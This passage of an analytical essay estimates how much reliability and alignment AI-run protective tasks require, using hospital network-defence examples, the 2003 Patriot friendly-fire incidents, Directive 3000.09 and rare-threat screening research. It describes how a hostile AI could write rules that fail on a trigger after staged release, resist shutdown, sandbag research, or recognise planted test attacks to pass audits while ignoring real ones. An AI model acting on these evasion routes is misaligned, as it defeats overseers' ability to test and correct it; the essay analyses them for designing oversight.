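The formula from the first section roughly estimates how much each change helps. Suppose a hospital group has 10,000 computers, receives 100 rule updates a year, and will tolerate losing 1,000 computer-hours a year to bad ones. At first, no check catches a bad update (u = 1), and each one crashes every computer for an average of 10 hours. The group then loses 100,000 computer-hours per bad update, so the tolerable rate of bad updates is 1,000 / (100 × 1 × 100,000) = 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time, again with invented figures.

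| Change | Share of bad updates missed | Loss from each one missed, in computer-hours | Tolerable rate of bad updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| Checks catch nine bad updates in ten | 10% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Remote repair cuts the average outage to 1 hour | 100% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Staged release stops a bad update after 1% of computers | 100% | 1,000 | 1% |
| Only the security program crashes, costing 6 minutes per computer | 100% | 1,000 | 1% |

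Staged release and user mode look equally good in this table, but only against honest mistakes. Suppose an AI wrote the rules instead of CrowdStrike's engineers. If it made a mistake like the one in July, the problem would show up in the first ring of computers. If it had hostile aims, it could write a rule that fails only in response to some rare event, and cause that event after the rule had reached every ring. The loss would then be 100,000 computer-hours, the same as without staging. User mode would still limit the crash to the security program, whenever the AI triggered it.

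Staged release therefore mostly reduces how much competence the task demands. Removing privilege reduces both the competence and the alignment the task demands, so it is the more valuable change if the overseers doubt the AI's aims. Customer control is somewhere in between, because a hospital that keeps a few essential machines on old rules also protects them from a hostile update, but only while it delays updating them.

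Moving software out of the kernel doesn't remove all its power, though. IlSoftware.it points out that a security program in user mode can still freeze, slow the computer down or apply bad rules. A product that can block programs could block the hospital's records system on every computer without crashing anything. To apply least privilege fully, the hospital would have to limit what the product can do as well as where its code runs. It could prevent the product from blocking a short list of essential programs, though attackers would then have a reason to disguise their software as one of them.

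### The case for privileged defenders

The main argument against taking privilege away from security software is that attackers could disable it more easily. Microsoft says security companies want their products to withstand malware, targeted attacks and dishonest employees, even when the attacker has administrator rights. A sensor that starts late or can be shut down by any administrator is of little use against someone who has stolen an administrator's password.

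Successful attacks are also expensive enough to justify some risk of outages. Dennis and colleagues cite figures showing that hospitals forced onto emergency procedures by an attack stay on them for an average of more than 24 days, at a cost of $10 million. ECU Health got through the July outage in little more than a day. On those figures alone, a hospital might reasonably accept an occasional crash if the defender prevented even one such attack. However, the comparison overstates the case for kernel access because it assumes that a product in user mode would have let the attack through.

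The argument is also stronger for some parts of a security product than for others. To resist tampering, the product may need some kernel code that starts early, watches what happens and protects the rest of the product. That doesn't mean the part that interprets frequently changing rules must also run in the kernel. Microsoft did something similar when it moved the code that reads font files from the kernel to user mode. A small kernel component that rarely changes is easier to test thoroughly than one that must process every new file of rules. If an attacker shut down the part in user mode, the kernel component could at least restart it or raise an alarm.

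Windows can also do more of the protecting itself, as the new platform is designed to allow. IlSoftware.it raises the concern that this makes detection depend more on one central Windows component and reduces security companies' independence. A flaw in that component could weaken several products at once. That risk is a fair reason to keep some variety among security products, but a weaker reason to give them all full kernel access.

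Tamper resistance is harder when the defender is an AI agent, because its overseers also need to be able to stop it. CrowdStrike (2026) sells security agents whose level of autonomy the customer sets and which analysts can pause mid-task. But an intruder who has taken over an analyst's account might be able to pause them too. Letting the agent refuse suspicious orders makes it harder for the intruder to stop, but also harder for the overseers. They can't tell from the outside whether it is refusing to shut down because it suspects an intruder or because it wants to keep running. The hospital can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by putting the stop control on a separate system that neither the agent nor anyone who breaks into the main network can reach. The agent can then ignore suspicious orders from the computers it guards, and the engineer can still switch it off.

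## Missile defence and automatic network defence: too little time for human review

A stop control is useful only if somebody has time to use it. In some protective work, the harm arrives before a person can study the situation and decide. Missile defence has faced this problem for decades, and computer network defence raises it too, now that the defender may be an AI agent.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

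The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and fires interceptor missiles at those it classifies as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado jet and an American F/A-18, killing three crew members.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The battery crew's screen showed it coming straight at them.

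The computer classified objects mainly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The computer also took into account whether an object answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, as friendly aircraft are supposed to do automatically. The Tornado's encrypted IFF didn't reply, probably because its power supply had failed, and the cockpit gave no warning of the fault. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery had not loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider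 picture of the airspace.

Less is public about the F/A-18 incident. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, apparently attributes it to a similar error, in which a battery mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Neither case involved misalignment, since the software applied criteria that people had given it, but both show how well human review works under severe time pressure.

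### What the crew's approval was worth

The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide, and they launched the missile themselves, in line with their rules for self-defence. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on recognising threats in general, not on spotting false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also let some of the operators' wider skills atrophy.

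The crew's approval was therefore a weak check. They had little to go on except the computer's classification and an unanswered IFF signal, so they were mostly confirming the computer's conclusion from its own evidence. In the earlier formula, u, the share of bad outputs that nobody catches, can be close to 1 even when a person has to approve the action.

Some of the time pressure also came from doctrine, since a crew trained to fire early gives up part of the little time it has. The inquiry found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, though waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a real missile.

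The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack. In the 30 days of the campaign, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, the board estimated that units had possibly millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. At an error rate of one in a million, two million observations would produce two shootdowns. The error rate is far higher when measured per engagement. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18% of engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets.

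The automation also did its main job. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. People are not reliably better under the same pressure. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed the Patriot's radar. The board says the pilot fired because he believed the battery was an enemy one.

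The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. That would help most in conditions like those of 2003, when there were few enemy missiles. But the board expected future wars to involve simultaneous missile and aircraft attacks, and operators would then have less time to use that control.

### Approval, veto and later review

A person can supervise an automatic defence by approving each act before it happens, by holding a veto so that the system acts unless she stops it, or by reviewing what it did afterwards. People often call all three "human oversight", but they offer very different protection.

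Approval and veto differ most when nobody responds. If the hospital's engineer is asleep, an AI that needs her approval does nothing, while an AI subject to her veto goes ahead. An AI with hostile aims could therefore get around a veto by acting when she is unlikely to be watching, whereas it would have to deceive her to get her approval.

A veto also needs a waiting period long enough for the person to understand the proposed act and short enough for the act to stop the threat. If the threat arrives before she can understand the act, no waiting period meets both conditions, and any decision she makes in time will be a guess.

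Later review can't prevent the first mistake. It works best when somebody can undo the action, for example by reconnecting a computer, but nobody can undo shooting down an aircraft. Review also depends on somebody monitoring the system. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. Of ten officials working on military AI projects, three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. This may be partly because some of the projects were at an early stage and didn't have monitoring plans yet.

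### The exemption in Directive 3000.09

US policy on autonomous weapons distinguishes between requiring an operator's approval and allowing an operator's veto. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. It is operator-supervised if it is designed to let an operator stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

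The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against time-critical attacks, or against saturation attacks, which try to overwhelm a defence with numbers. The exempt weapons must target equipment, not people. A Patriot battery set to defend a base automatically against missiles would seem to qualify.

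Exempt weapons still have to go through realistic testing and legal review, and their operators still need training. But they skip an additional review by senior officials, who would verify, among other things, that the weapon's way of selecting targets accounts for risks to non-targets and that somebody will monitor changes in the conditions of use. The first check is directly relevant to the Tornado case, and the second to a protocol that was designed for heavy missile attacks but was used where many friendly aircraft were flying.

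The exemption has grown since the 2012 version of the directive, when it covered only Department of Defense systems defending manned installations, or manned platforms from on board. The 2023 version allows the weapon to be elsewhere on a network, and adds a separate exemption for systems that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. Breaking Defense reported one analyst's view that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The added exemption doesn't require the attack to be time-critical, and the vehicle may have nobody on board.

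These rules may already have changed. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September. Other recent policy gives more weight to speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a September memo on defences against drones tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The memo also allows interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable.

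NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a targeting doctrine, approved in April, that envisages AI initiating actions while people monitor it. People would move from approving actions towards vetoing them. The doctrine cites the speed of future warfare as a reason but also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that the Pentagon's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

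### Does urgency lower the alignment demanded?

There is a reasonable case for the exemption. The preface to CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017) points out that the US military has decades of experience with automation. Delaying a defensive weapon can leave troops exposed to the attack it was meant to stop. The exemption's conditions also limit the possible harm, since the weapon must defend something specific, target equipment and have an operator who can stop it.

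But those conditions protect less than they appear to. If a computer classifies a crewed aircraft as a missile, the aircraft appears to satisfy the rule about equipment until somebody notices the mistake. The operator's power to stop the weapon is of little use if she has only a minute and no independent information.

The exemption also confuses two kinds of delay. An attack that arrives in a minute justifies firing without waiting for approval of each shot, but not skipping a review that takes place months or years earlier, while engineers are still designing the weapon. Checks before fielding matter more if nobody will have time to check the weapon's decisions in battle. Only an urgent need to field the weapon justifies hurrying those checks, and the directive already covers that case separately by letting senior officials request a waiver for urgent military need.

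The danger of waiting can still affect how much alignment a task demands. People facing a missile attack may accept a greater risk of friendly fire than they would in peacetime, which raises T, the loss they will tolerate. But time pressure also raises u, the share of bad shots that go uncaught. Suppose careful approval would catch nine bad shots in ten. Removing it raises u from 0.1 to 1, so if T stays the same, the tolerable rate of bad shots falls to a tenth. To keep that rate unchanged, people would have to tolerate ten times the loss. They might do so to avoid losing a base, but they would be accepting more harm, and the task would be no safer to hand to an unreliable system.

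### Two kinds of speed in network defence

Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities, so its exemption does not apply to the hospital's network. The same problem arises there in two forms, which need different responses.

One kind of speed is how soon attackers use a flaw after it becomes public. Models like Mythos Preview, which can quickly turn a published fix into an attack, are likely to shorten this time, so the hospital has to install fixes sooner. It may have to shorten its tests or skip the stages of a staged release, both of which let more bad patches through. Even so, an engineer who has a few hours can test the patch on one machine before approving it, so this kind of speed leaves less time for human review but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

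The other is how fast an intruder moves once inside. If he has stolen a password that works on every machine, he may need only minutes, and he can pick a time when the engineer is asleep. Security software can respond by disabling an account or by isolating a computer, which means cutting its connections to the rest of the network. Installing patches faster won't stop this intruder, because he has already got past the flaw they fix.

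### Ten minutes to review, five to spread

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital has 400 computers and an attack can spread from one to all of them in five minutes. The AI notices the attack on the first computer immediately, but the engineer needs ten minutes to wake up, read the logs and decide what to do. If the attack reaches every computer, each will be out of use for ten hours, a total of 4,000 computer-hours.

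| Human role | When the AI isolates the first computer | If the attack is real | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | After 10 minutes | All 400 computers are already lost | The engineer refuses and nothing happens |
| Veto, with a two-minute wait | After 2 minutes, unless she objects | The attack has a two-minute start | One computer is cut off for 8 minutes |
| Later review | At once | The attack stops at one computer | One computer is cut off for 10 minutes |

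Requiring the engineer's approval is useless against the real attack. Letting her veto the action is hardly better as a check, since she would have to object eight minutes before she understood the alarm. Reviewing the action afterwards works best if the AI is usually right and she can easily reconnect the computer.

Wrongly isolating one computer for ten minutes loses a sixth of a computer-hour. Waiting loses 4,000 computer-hours when the attack is real, so acting first is worthwhile if more than about one alarm in 24,000 is real. If the AI can stop the attack only by disconnecting the whole network, a false alarm loses about 67 computer-hours, and acting first is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 60 is real. A detector could meet either threshold even if most of its alarms were false.

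The alignment demanded changes much more. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 alarms a year and will tolerate losing 100 computer-hours a year to wrongful isolation. Nobody reviews the act first, so u is 1. If the AI can isolate only the computer that raised the alarm, the tolerable rate of wrongful isolation is 100 / (1,000 × 1 × 1/6) = 60%. If it disconnects the whole network, the tolerable rate is 100 / (1,000 × 1 × 67), or about 0.15%. The attack is just as fast in both cases and waiting does as much harm, but the tolerable rate is about 400 times lower in the second. Urgency can therefore justify letting the AI act without approval, but it isn't enough to establish that the AI is reliable enough to do so.

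The calculation also leaves out what the computers are for. A ten-minute outage is a nuisance on a billing computer but could be much worse on the system that shows a surgeon her patient's scans, and a hostile AI would choose the surgeon's system.

### Limits set in advance

The natural reply is that people can do the review before the emergency, when they can calmly decide which acts the AI may take without asking and require approval for everything else. War on the Rocks makes a similar argument about weapons. It says that talk of humans "in the loop" falsely implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, and that the emphasis should be on the judgement people exercise when they authorise force before deployment.

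This is largely right for the hospital. It could let the AI isolate up to 20 office computers at a time for up to 15 minutes, after which they reconnect unless the engineer decides otherwise. The AI couldn't affect the operating theatres or the engineer's account. If a separate program enforces these limits, the worst single act would mean a loss of 5 computer-hours, whatever the AI's aims. A daily limit is also necessary, because the hospital would lose 480 computer-hours a day if the AI repeated the act around the clock.

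An AI that may isolate only 20 computers can't contain an attack that reaches 50 at once. An attacker who learns the limit could also set off 20 false alarms and then attack elsewhere. Raising the limit to 400 would deal with both problems, but it would also restore the power that made the AI dangerous.

Limits can also depend on a judgement that the AI makes itself. The Patriot crew had permission to fire at anti-radiation missiles and, according to their screen, they stayed within that limit. It didn't protect the Tornado because the system had misclassified the aircraft as one of those missiles. A rule that the hospital's AI may disconnect the whole network "during a serious attack" has the same weakness. Limits on how many machines the AI may disconnect, or for how long, are more reliable because a simple program can enforce them without knowing whether there is an attack. For missile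 defence, the Defense Science Board suggested safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. A ban on firing into a corridor would protect an aircraft with broken IFF even if the computer had misclassified it. However, an enemy who discovered the corridor could send a missile along it.

Conditions also change after people write the limits. An office computer that was safe to isolate in January may be showing scans to a busy ward by June. Unless somebody keeps the limits up to date, the AI can do serious damage while obeying all of them.

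Limits on what an AI may do also don't protect against its failure to act. If it ignores the first infected computer, by mistake or on purpose, the attack spreads even though the AI has stayed within every limit.

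## Screening for rare threats: misses that leave no trace

If the hospital's AI wrongly cuts off a working computer, somebody phones the engineer to complain, but nobody calls if it ignores an intruder. Any screener can make these two errors. At an airport, an officer decides within seconds from an X-ray image whether a bag is harmless. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that this decision determines whether staff search the bag again. The second search reveals a false alarm, but a missed gun goes onto the aircraft undiscovered because nobody searches the bag again.

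### Few powers, high stakes

Suppose the hospital has a monitor that can only read logs and send the engineer messages. The loss from a missed attack depends on the intruder's access, which may be much wider than the monitor's. A ranking based only on the monitor's privileges would leave out this loss and place the job among the safest to give an AI.

In the network-defence example, the hospital lost 4,000 computer-hours to an attack that nobody stopped, and it would tolerate losing 100 a year to the AI's mistakes. If 10 of the year's 1,000 alerts come from real attacks, and nothing else will stop an attack the monitor ignores, the tolerable miss rate is 100 / (10 × 1 × 4,000) = 0.25%, or one miss every 40 years. With the same tolerance, an AI that can isolate one computer at a time could do so wrongly 600 times a year, and an AI that can disconnect the whole network could do so wrongly once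 or twice. The monitor therefore has to be the most reliable of the three, even though it has no power over any machine.

### Why people miss rare targets

People find it hard to meet a standard like that, partly because threats are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked 12 people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects, rather like an X-ray of a suitcase. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

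The observers also gave up sooner when tools were rare, since "nothing there" was nearly always the right answer. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that training didn't remove the effect in new airport staff. Even rarer items may be missed more often. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

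Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working clinic miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with known cancers, and 50 without, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the images the radiologists saw showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers (30%). Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study.

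Training could lead software to dismiss alerts by default, as boredom can lead people to. A program that answered "harmless" to all 1,000 of the hospital's alerts would be right 99% of the time. Developers who reward a model mainly for overall accuracy on such data may get one that misses many attacks.

### When an automatic aid says nothing

A monitor's misses would matter less if the engineer kept reading the logs herself, but an experiment published in 1999 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick suggests that she may not. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, which contained 100 events that called for pressing a button, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events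 and gave wrong instructions six times. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions: events missed, out of the 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Commissions: wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | No instructions given |
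| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid helped overall, but when it failed to announce an event, the students who had it missed that event nearly 14 times as often as those without it. Overconfidence in the aid can't fully explain this, because on average the students thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. So warning the engineer that her monitor is imperfect may not keep her reading the logs.

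Commission errors also affect professionals. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire warning. They had five other signs of fire to check, and afterwards they said the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

An honest aid with that record is worth having, but people relying on a hostile one would find it hard to notice which six events it had deliberately left out.

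### Counting misses with planted threats

The hospital can't easily measure its monitor's miss rate from real attacks. At ten attacks a year, it would take 30 years to collect 300, and the count would leave out any that nobody discovered. The usual solution is to plant threats whose locations the testers know. Many airports do this with threat image projection, software that adds stored pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives two further reasons for the practice. Officers see threats more often, and they get feedback, which real threats hardly ever provide.

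Suppose the hospital plants 300 attacks and the monitor reports them all. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all 300 is (1 − m)^300, which falls to 5% when m is about 1%. A monitor with a higher miss rate would miss at least one planted attack at least 95% of the time, so 1% is called the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. Dividing 3 by the number of planted attacks gives a quick estimate of this bound. To lower the bound to the 0.25% that the hospital needs, the monitor would have to report about 1,200 planted attacks without a miss.

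The bound applies only to attacks like the planted ones. If all 300 involved malicious email attachments, the result is almost useless for estimating how often an intruder with a stolen password would be missed. Planting also does less to keep people alert if the planted items are unlike the real threat. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which people got better at finding a rare tool if other tools appeared often, but a water bottle in 44% of the images didn't help them find a rare gun.

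Planting test threats can also make people more willing to raise an alarm without making them better at telling threats from harmless cases. When Chen and Howe added extra targets to a simulated search for tumours, volunteers found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. If a hospital plants test attacks to keep its analysts alert, they may also spend more time investigating false alarms.

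### When the screener can recognise a test

The 1% bound depends on the monitor treating planted attacks the same way it treats real ones. A monitor that can tell them apart could report every planted attack and ignore some real ones.

AI models already have some ability to tell tests from real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises findings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recognise alignment tests and often worked out their exact purpose. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from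 each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. An earlier benchmark reported scores of up to 0.95 on agents' work.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but did not study whether models act on that recognition. They cite other experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal signals of test awareness and its safety-related behaviour changed. Anthropic also found that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model that can recognise tests could also withhold effort in research whenever it judged that nobody was testing it.

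A hostile monitor could pass the 300-case test even if it can't perfectly distinguish planted attacks from real ones. If it ignores only the attacks that look least like plants, and misses just one planted attack in 1,000, it has about a 74% chance of reporting all 300. The table shows the share of real attacks it could ignore, assuming that its estimates of how likely each attack is to be planted follow two bell curves of equal width, one for planted attacks and one for real ones.

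| Score for telling planted from real | Real attacks it could ignore |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 0.1% |
| 0.76 | 2% |
| 0.89 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 22% |

In the last three rows, the hospital would probably conclude, wrongly, that the miss rate was below 1%. The figures are only illustrative, because the published scores come from comparing test sessions with ordinary use, and picking out one planted attack in a hospital's real logs could be harder or easier. The monitor would also need a reason to let attacks through, which none of these studies establishes.

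More realistic planted attacks would make the test more reliable. The hospital could replay past attacks with the details changed, or pay security testers to break into the network without warning. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms invented names and suitable medical histories, and no radiologist in the clinic reported recognising one as planted. The engineer could also ask an AI model to sort planted attacks from real ones, and improve the planted ones until the model did no better than guessing. She should use several models, since a hostile monitor could deliberately fail to tell them apart. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes honest answers.

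### AI that sorts security alerts

Companies already sell AI agents that investigate security alerts and decide which ones people need to see. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, measures the share of real incidents they catch and the share of harmless alerts they dismiss. It estimates that experienced human analysts catch about 85–90% of real incidents and dismiss 70–80% of harmless alerts.

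At the midpoints of those ranges, the hospital's analysts would miss 1.25 of its 10 real attacks a year and escalate 248 of the 990 harmless alerts. Their miss rate of 12.5% is 50 times the rate the hospital could tolerate if it had no other protection. An AI whose miss rate is far above the tolerable one might therefore still do better than the analysts.

*SIR-Bench* combines the two shares into one score that gives much more weight to catching incidents, and the analysts score about 0.86. If the score follows the standard formula for such averages, an agent that caught every attack but dismissed only half the harmless alerts would score 0.91. It would send the engineer 495 false alarms a year, twice as many as the analysts would. Whether the agent is better than the analysts depends on whether she has time to read them.

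Reported miss rates also depend on who decided what counted as an attack. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a system called AACT that learned from analysts' past decisions to close harmless alerts and escalate critical ones, and says that low miss rates have been reported for systems of this kind. If evaluators treat the analysts' decisions as correct, an attack that both the analysts and the AI dismissed will count as a correct dismissal. Planted attacks avoid this problem because the tester knows in advance that they are attacks.

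False alarms are much easier to find than misses. *The Real Reason You Won't Hand the Work to AI*, by the security company Huntress, describes an AI model that studied a break-in that had set off no alarms and proposed a new detection rule based on an identifier in the intruder's activity. The identifier belonged to the ordinary Outlook desktop program, which more than 17% of Huntress's customer organisations use. A search across all the customers exposed the mistake before anyone relied on the rule. The replacement rule has so far detected two real attacks and raised no false alarms, but these results don't show how many similar attacks it has missed.

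### Exceptions to the rule

Omissions are not always worse than commissions, because some misses come to light quickly. If the monitor overlooks ransomware, which locks a victim's files for ransom, staff will find out when they can't open patient records. Another layer of defence may also catch what the monitor missed. If a second layer stopped nine in ten of the missed attacks, the tolerable miss rate in the hospital example would rise from 0.25% to 2.5%.

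Some errors of commission, however, cannot be undone. The Patriot crew soon learned of their mistake, but the men in the Tornado were already dead. People can also fail to stop a wrong act even when the evidence against it is in front of them. In Skitka's experiment, the students followed 65% of the wrong instructions but missed 41% of the unannounced events.

False alarms can also cause misses. *CORTEX* cites the data breach at the retailer Target as an example of the danger of too many alerts. Security products had flagged the intrusion, but their alerts were lost among the many others. A screener that reports everything may therefore protect an organisation no better than one that reports too little.

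An omission is usually dangerous because it can go undiscovered for a long time. *CORTEX* cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a data breach. Suppose the monitor can't detect one kind of attack, which arrives once a month. If the hospital takes 241 days to discover the problem, about eight attacks will have got through. If the monitor instead isolates the wrong computer, someone may complain within ten minutes, and the engineer can correct the fault before it happens again. The danger of late discovery applies much more to spies who quietly copy records than to attackers who want the hospital to notice them.

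### When a second screener helps

Suppose two screeners each miss 10% of threats. If their misses are independent, only 1% of threats get past both. If they miss the same threats, 10% still get through. Most pairs are probably somewhere in between. If 2% of threats are invisible to both and the remaining misses are random, the two together miss about 2.7%. A third screener with the same blind spot lowers this to just over 2%, and adding more can't bring it below 2%.

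*Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024) distinguishes random errors from deterministic ones, which happen every time a target appears in a particular place in a particular scene. When people look for a letter T among Ls, their misses are mostly random, according to *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025), so missing a T once hardly changes the chance of missing it the next time. But faint targets produce repeated misses. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people saw each display twice. When it contained two clear Ts, they missed a T both times in 4.8% of displays, about what chance would produce. When one T was faint, the figure was 17.8%. A second look therefore helps much less when the target is hard to see than when misses are random.

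A second person doesn't guarantee an independent check either. Chen and Howe report that in earlier baggage experiments, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. The mammogram study was more encouraging, since each of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed was found by at least one of the six radiologists in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six. But the radiologists in the laboratory worked under different conditions, which may have helped as much as having more readers.

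As with checking patches, using models from different companies is better than using two copies of one model. But if both read only the network logs, both will miss an attack that leaves no trace there. The hospital would get more from a second monitor that watches the files on each computer. It could also have staff report anything odd to the engineer without going through either AI.

The second screener must also see what the first one dismissed. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third reads it if they disagree. If the hospital's engineer reads only the alerts her AI escalates, she can correct its false alarms but none of its misses. Reading a sample of the dismissed alerts helps only a little. If an AI as good as the human analysts dismissed about 744 alerts a year, a random sample of 50 would have about a 7% chance of including any given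 missed attack.

Having two independent monitors read every alert would catch far more attacks, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly escalated 25% of harmless alerts, and the engineer investigated whatever either one escalated, she would have 433 false alarms a year, compared with 248 from one monitor. If she can't keep up and starts closing alerts unread, she will miss some of the attacks that the second monitor caught.

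## Safety research done by AI: conclusions that are hard to check

Before a hospital relies on an AI monitor, it will want evidence that the underlying model reports honestly. AI systems are starting to do this kind of research. An AI might design the honesty tests, run them, and write a paper concluding that the model is trustworthy.

The job seems to require little alignment by most of the criteria. The AI produces only text and code, and it can work in a sealed container without access to any hospital's network. Nobody needs the paper within minutes, so people have time to review it, and the publisher can withdraw it if someone finds a mistake.

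But people act on the conclusion. If 500 hospitals install the monitor because of the paper, and it misses one attack at each, together they lose 2 million computer-hours at the earlier figure of 4,000 per attack. The AI that wrote the paper never used any of those computers, and withdrawing the paper won't undo the attacks. Developers also use safety research to decide whether to release a model, and may use it to decide whether that model should do the next round of safety research.

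### Carlsmith's case for automation

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that developers should try extremely hard to have AI do alignment research, because he expects AI to speed up the work of making AI more capable. If alignment research still depends on a small number of slow humans, they may run out of time.

His goal is an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He thinks building one is probably much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, and that it could help with that harder problem. The main obstacle he examines is evaluation, because developers can't easily train or trust an AI whose research they can't judge.

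People can judge a piece of work by examining the output or the process that produced it. To assess a string theory textbook, a physicist would check the claims, while someone who knows no physics could ask about its peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it. Most judgements combine the two. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Likewise, a scientist reviewing a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer, but she may have no such evidence about an AI.

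How well people can judge the output depends on the type of research. The easiest case is work to improve a number, such as how often a model gives in to a user's mistaken opinion. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, researchers have to interpret their experiments, but they can test an interpretation by making predictions and running more. He puts a lot of alignment research in this category and calls such research empirical. One of his examples is the finding that training a model on insecure code made it notably misaligned. Another laboratory could check this finding by repeating the training.

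People can't test conceptual research when they need to judge it, so they have to rely on thought and argument. Examples in alignment include working out which threats to expect and writing a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The category depends on how people can check the work, not on how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

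### His hopes and worries

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about empirical alignment research. People have a good record of judging work in physics and biology, and AI researchers have some advantages over biologists. They can inspect and alter a model's internal workings directly, and their experiments run at the speed of a computer.

He also thinks that a lot of automated empirical work could improve how people judge conceptual work. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI help lets people find mistakes they had missed. If a method works on questions with known answers, that is some evidence that it will also work on questions nobody has answered yet.

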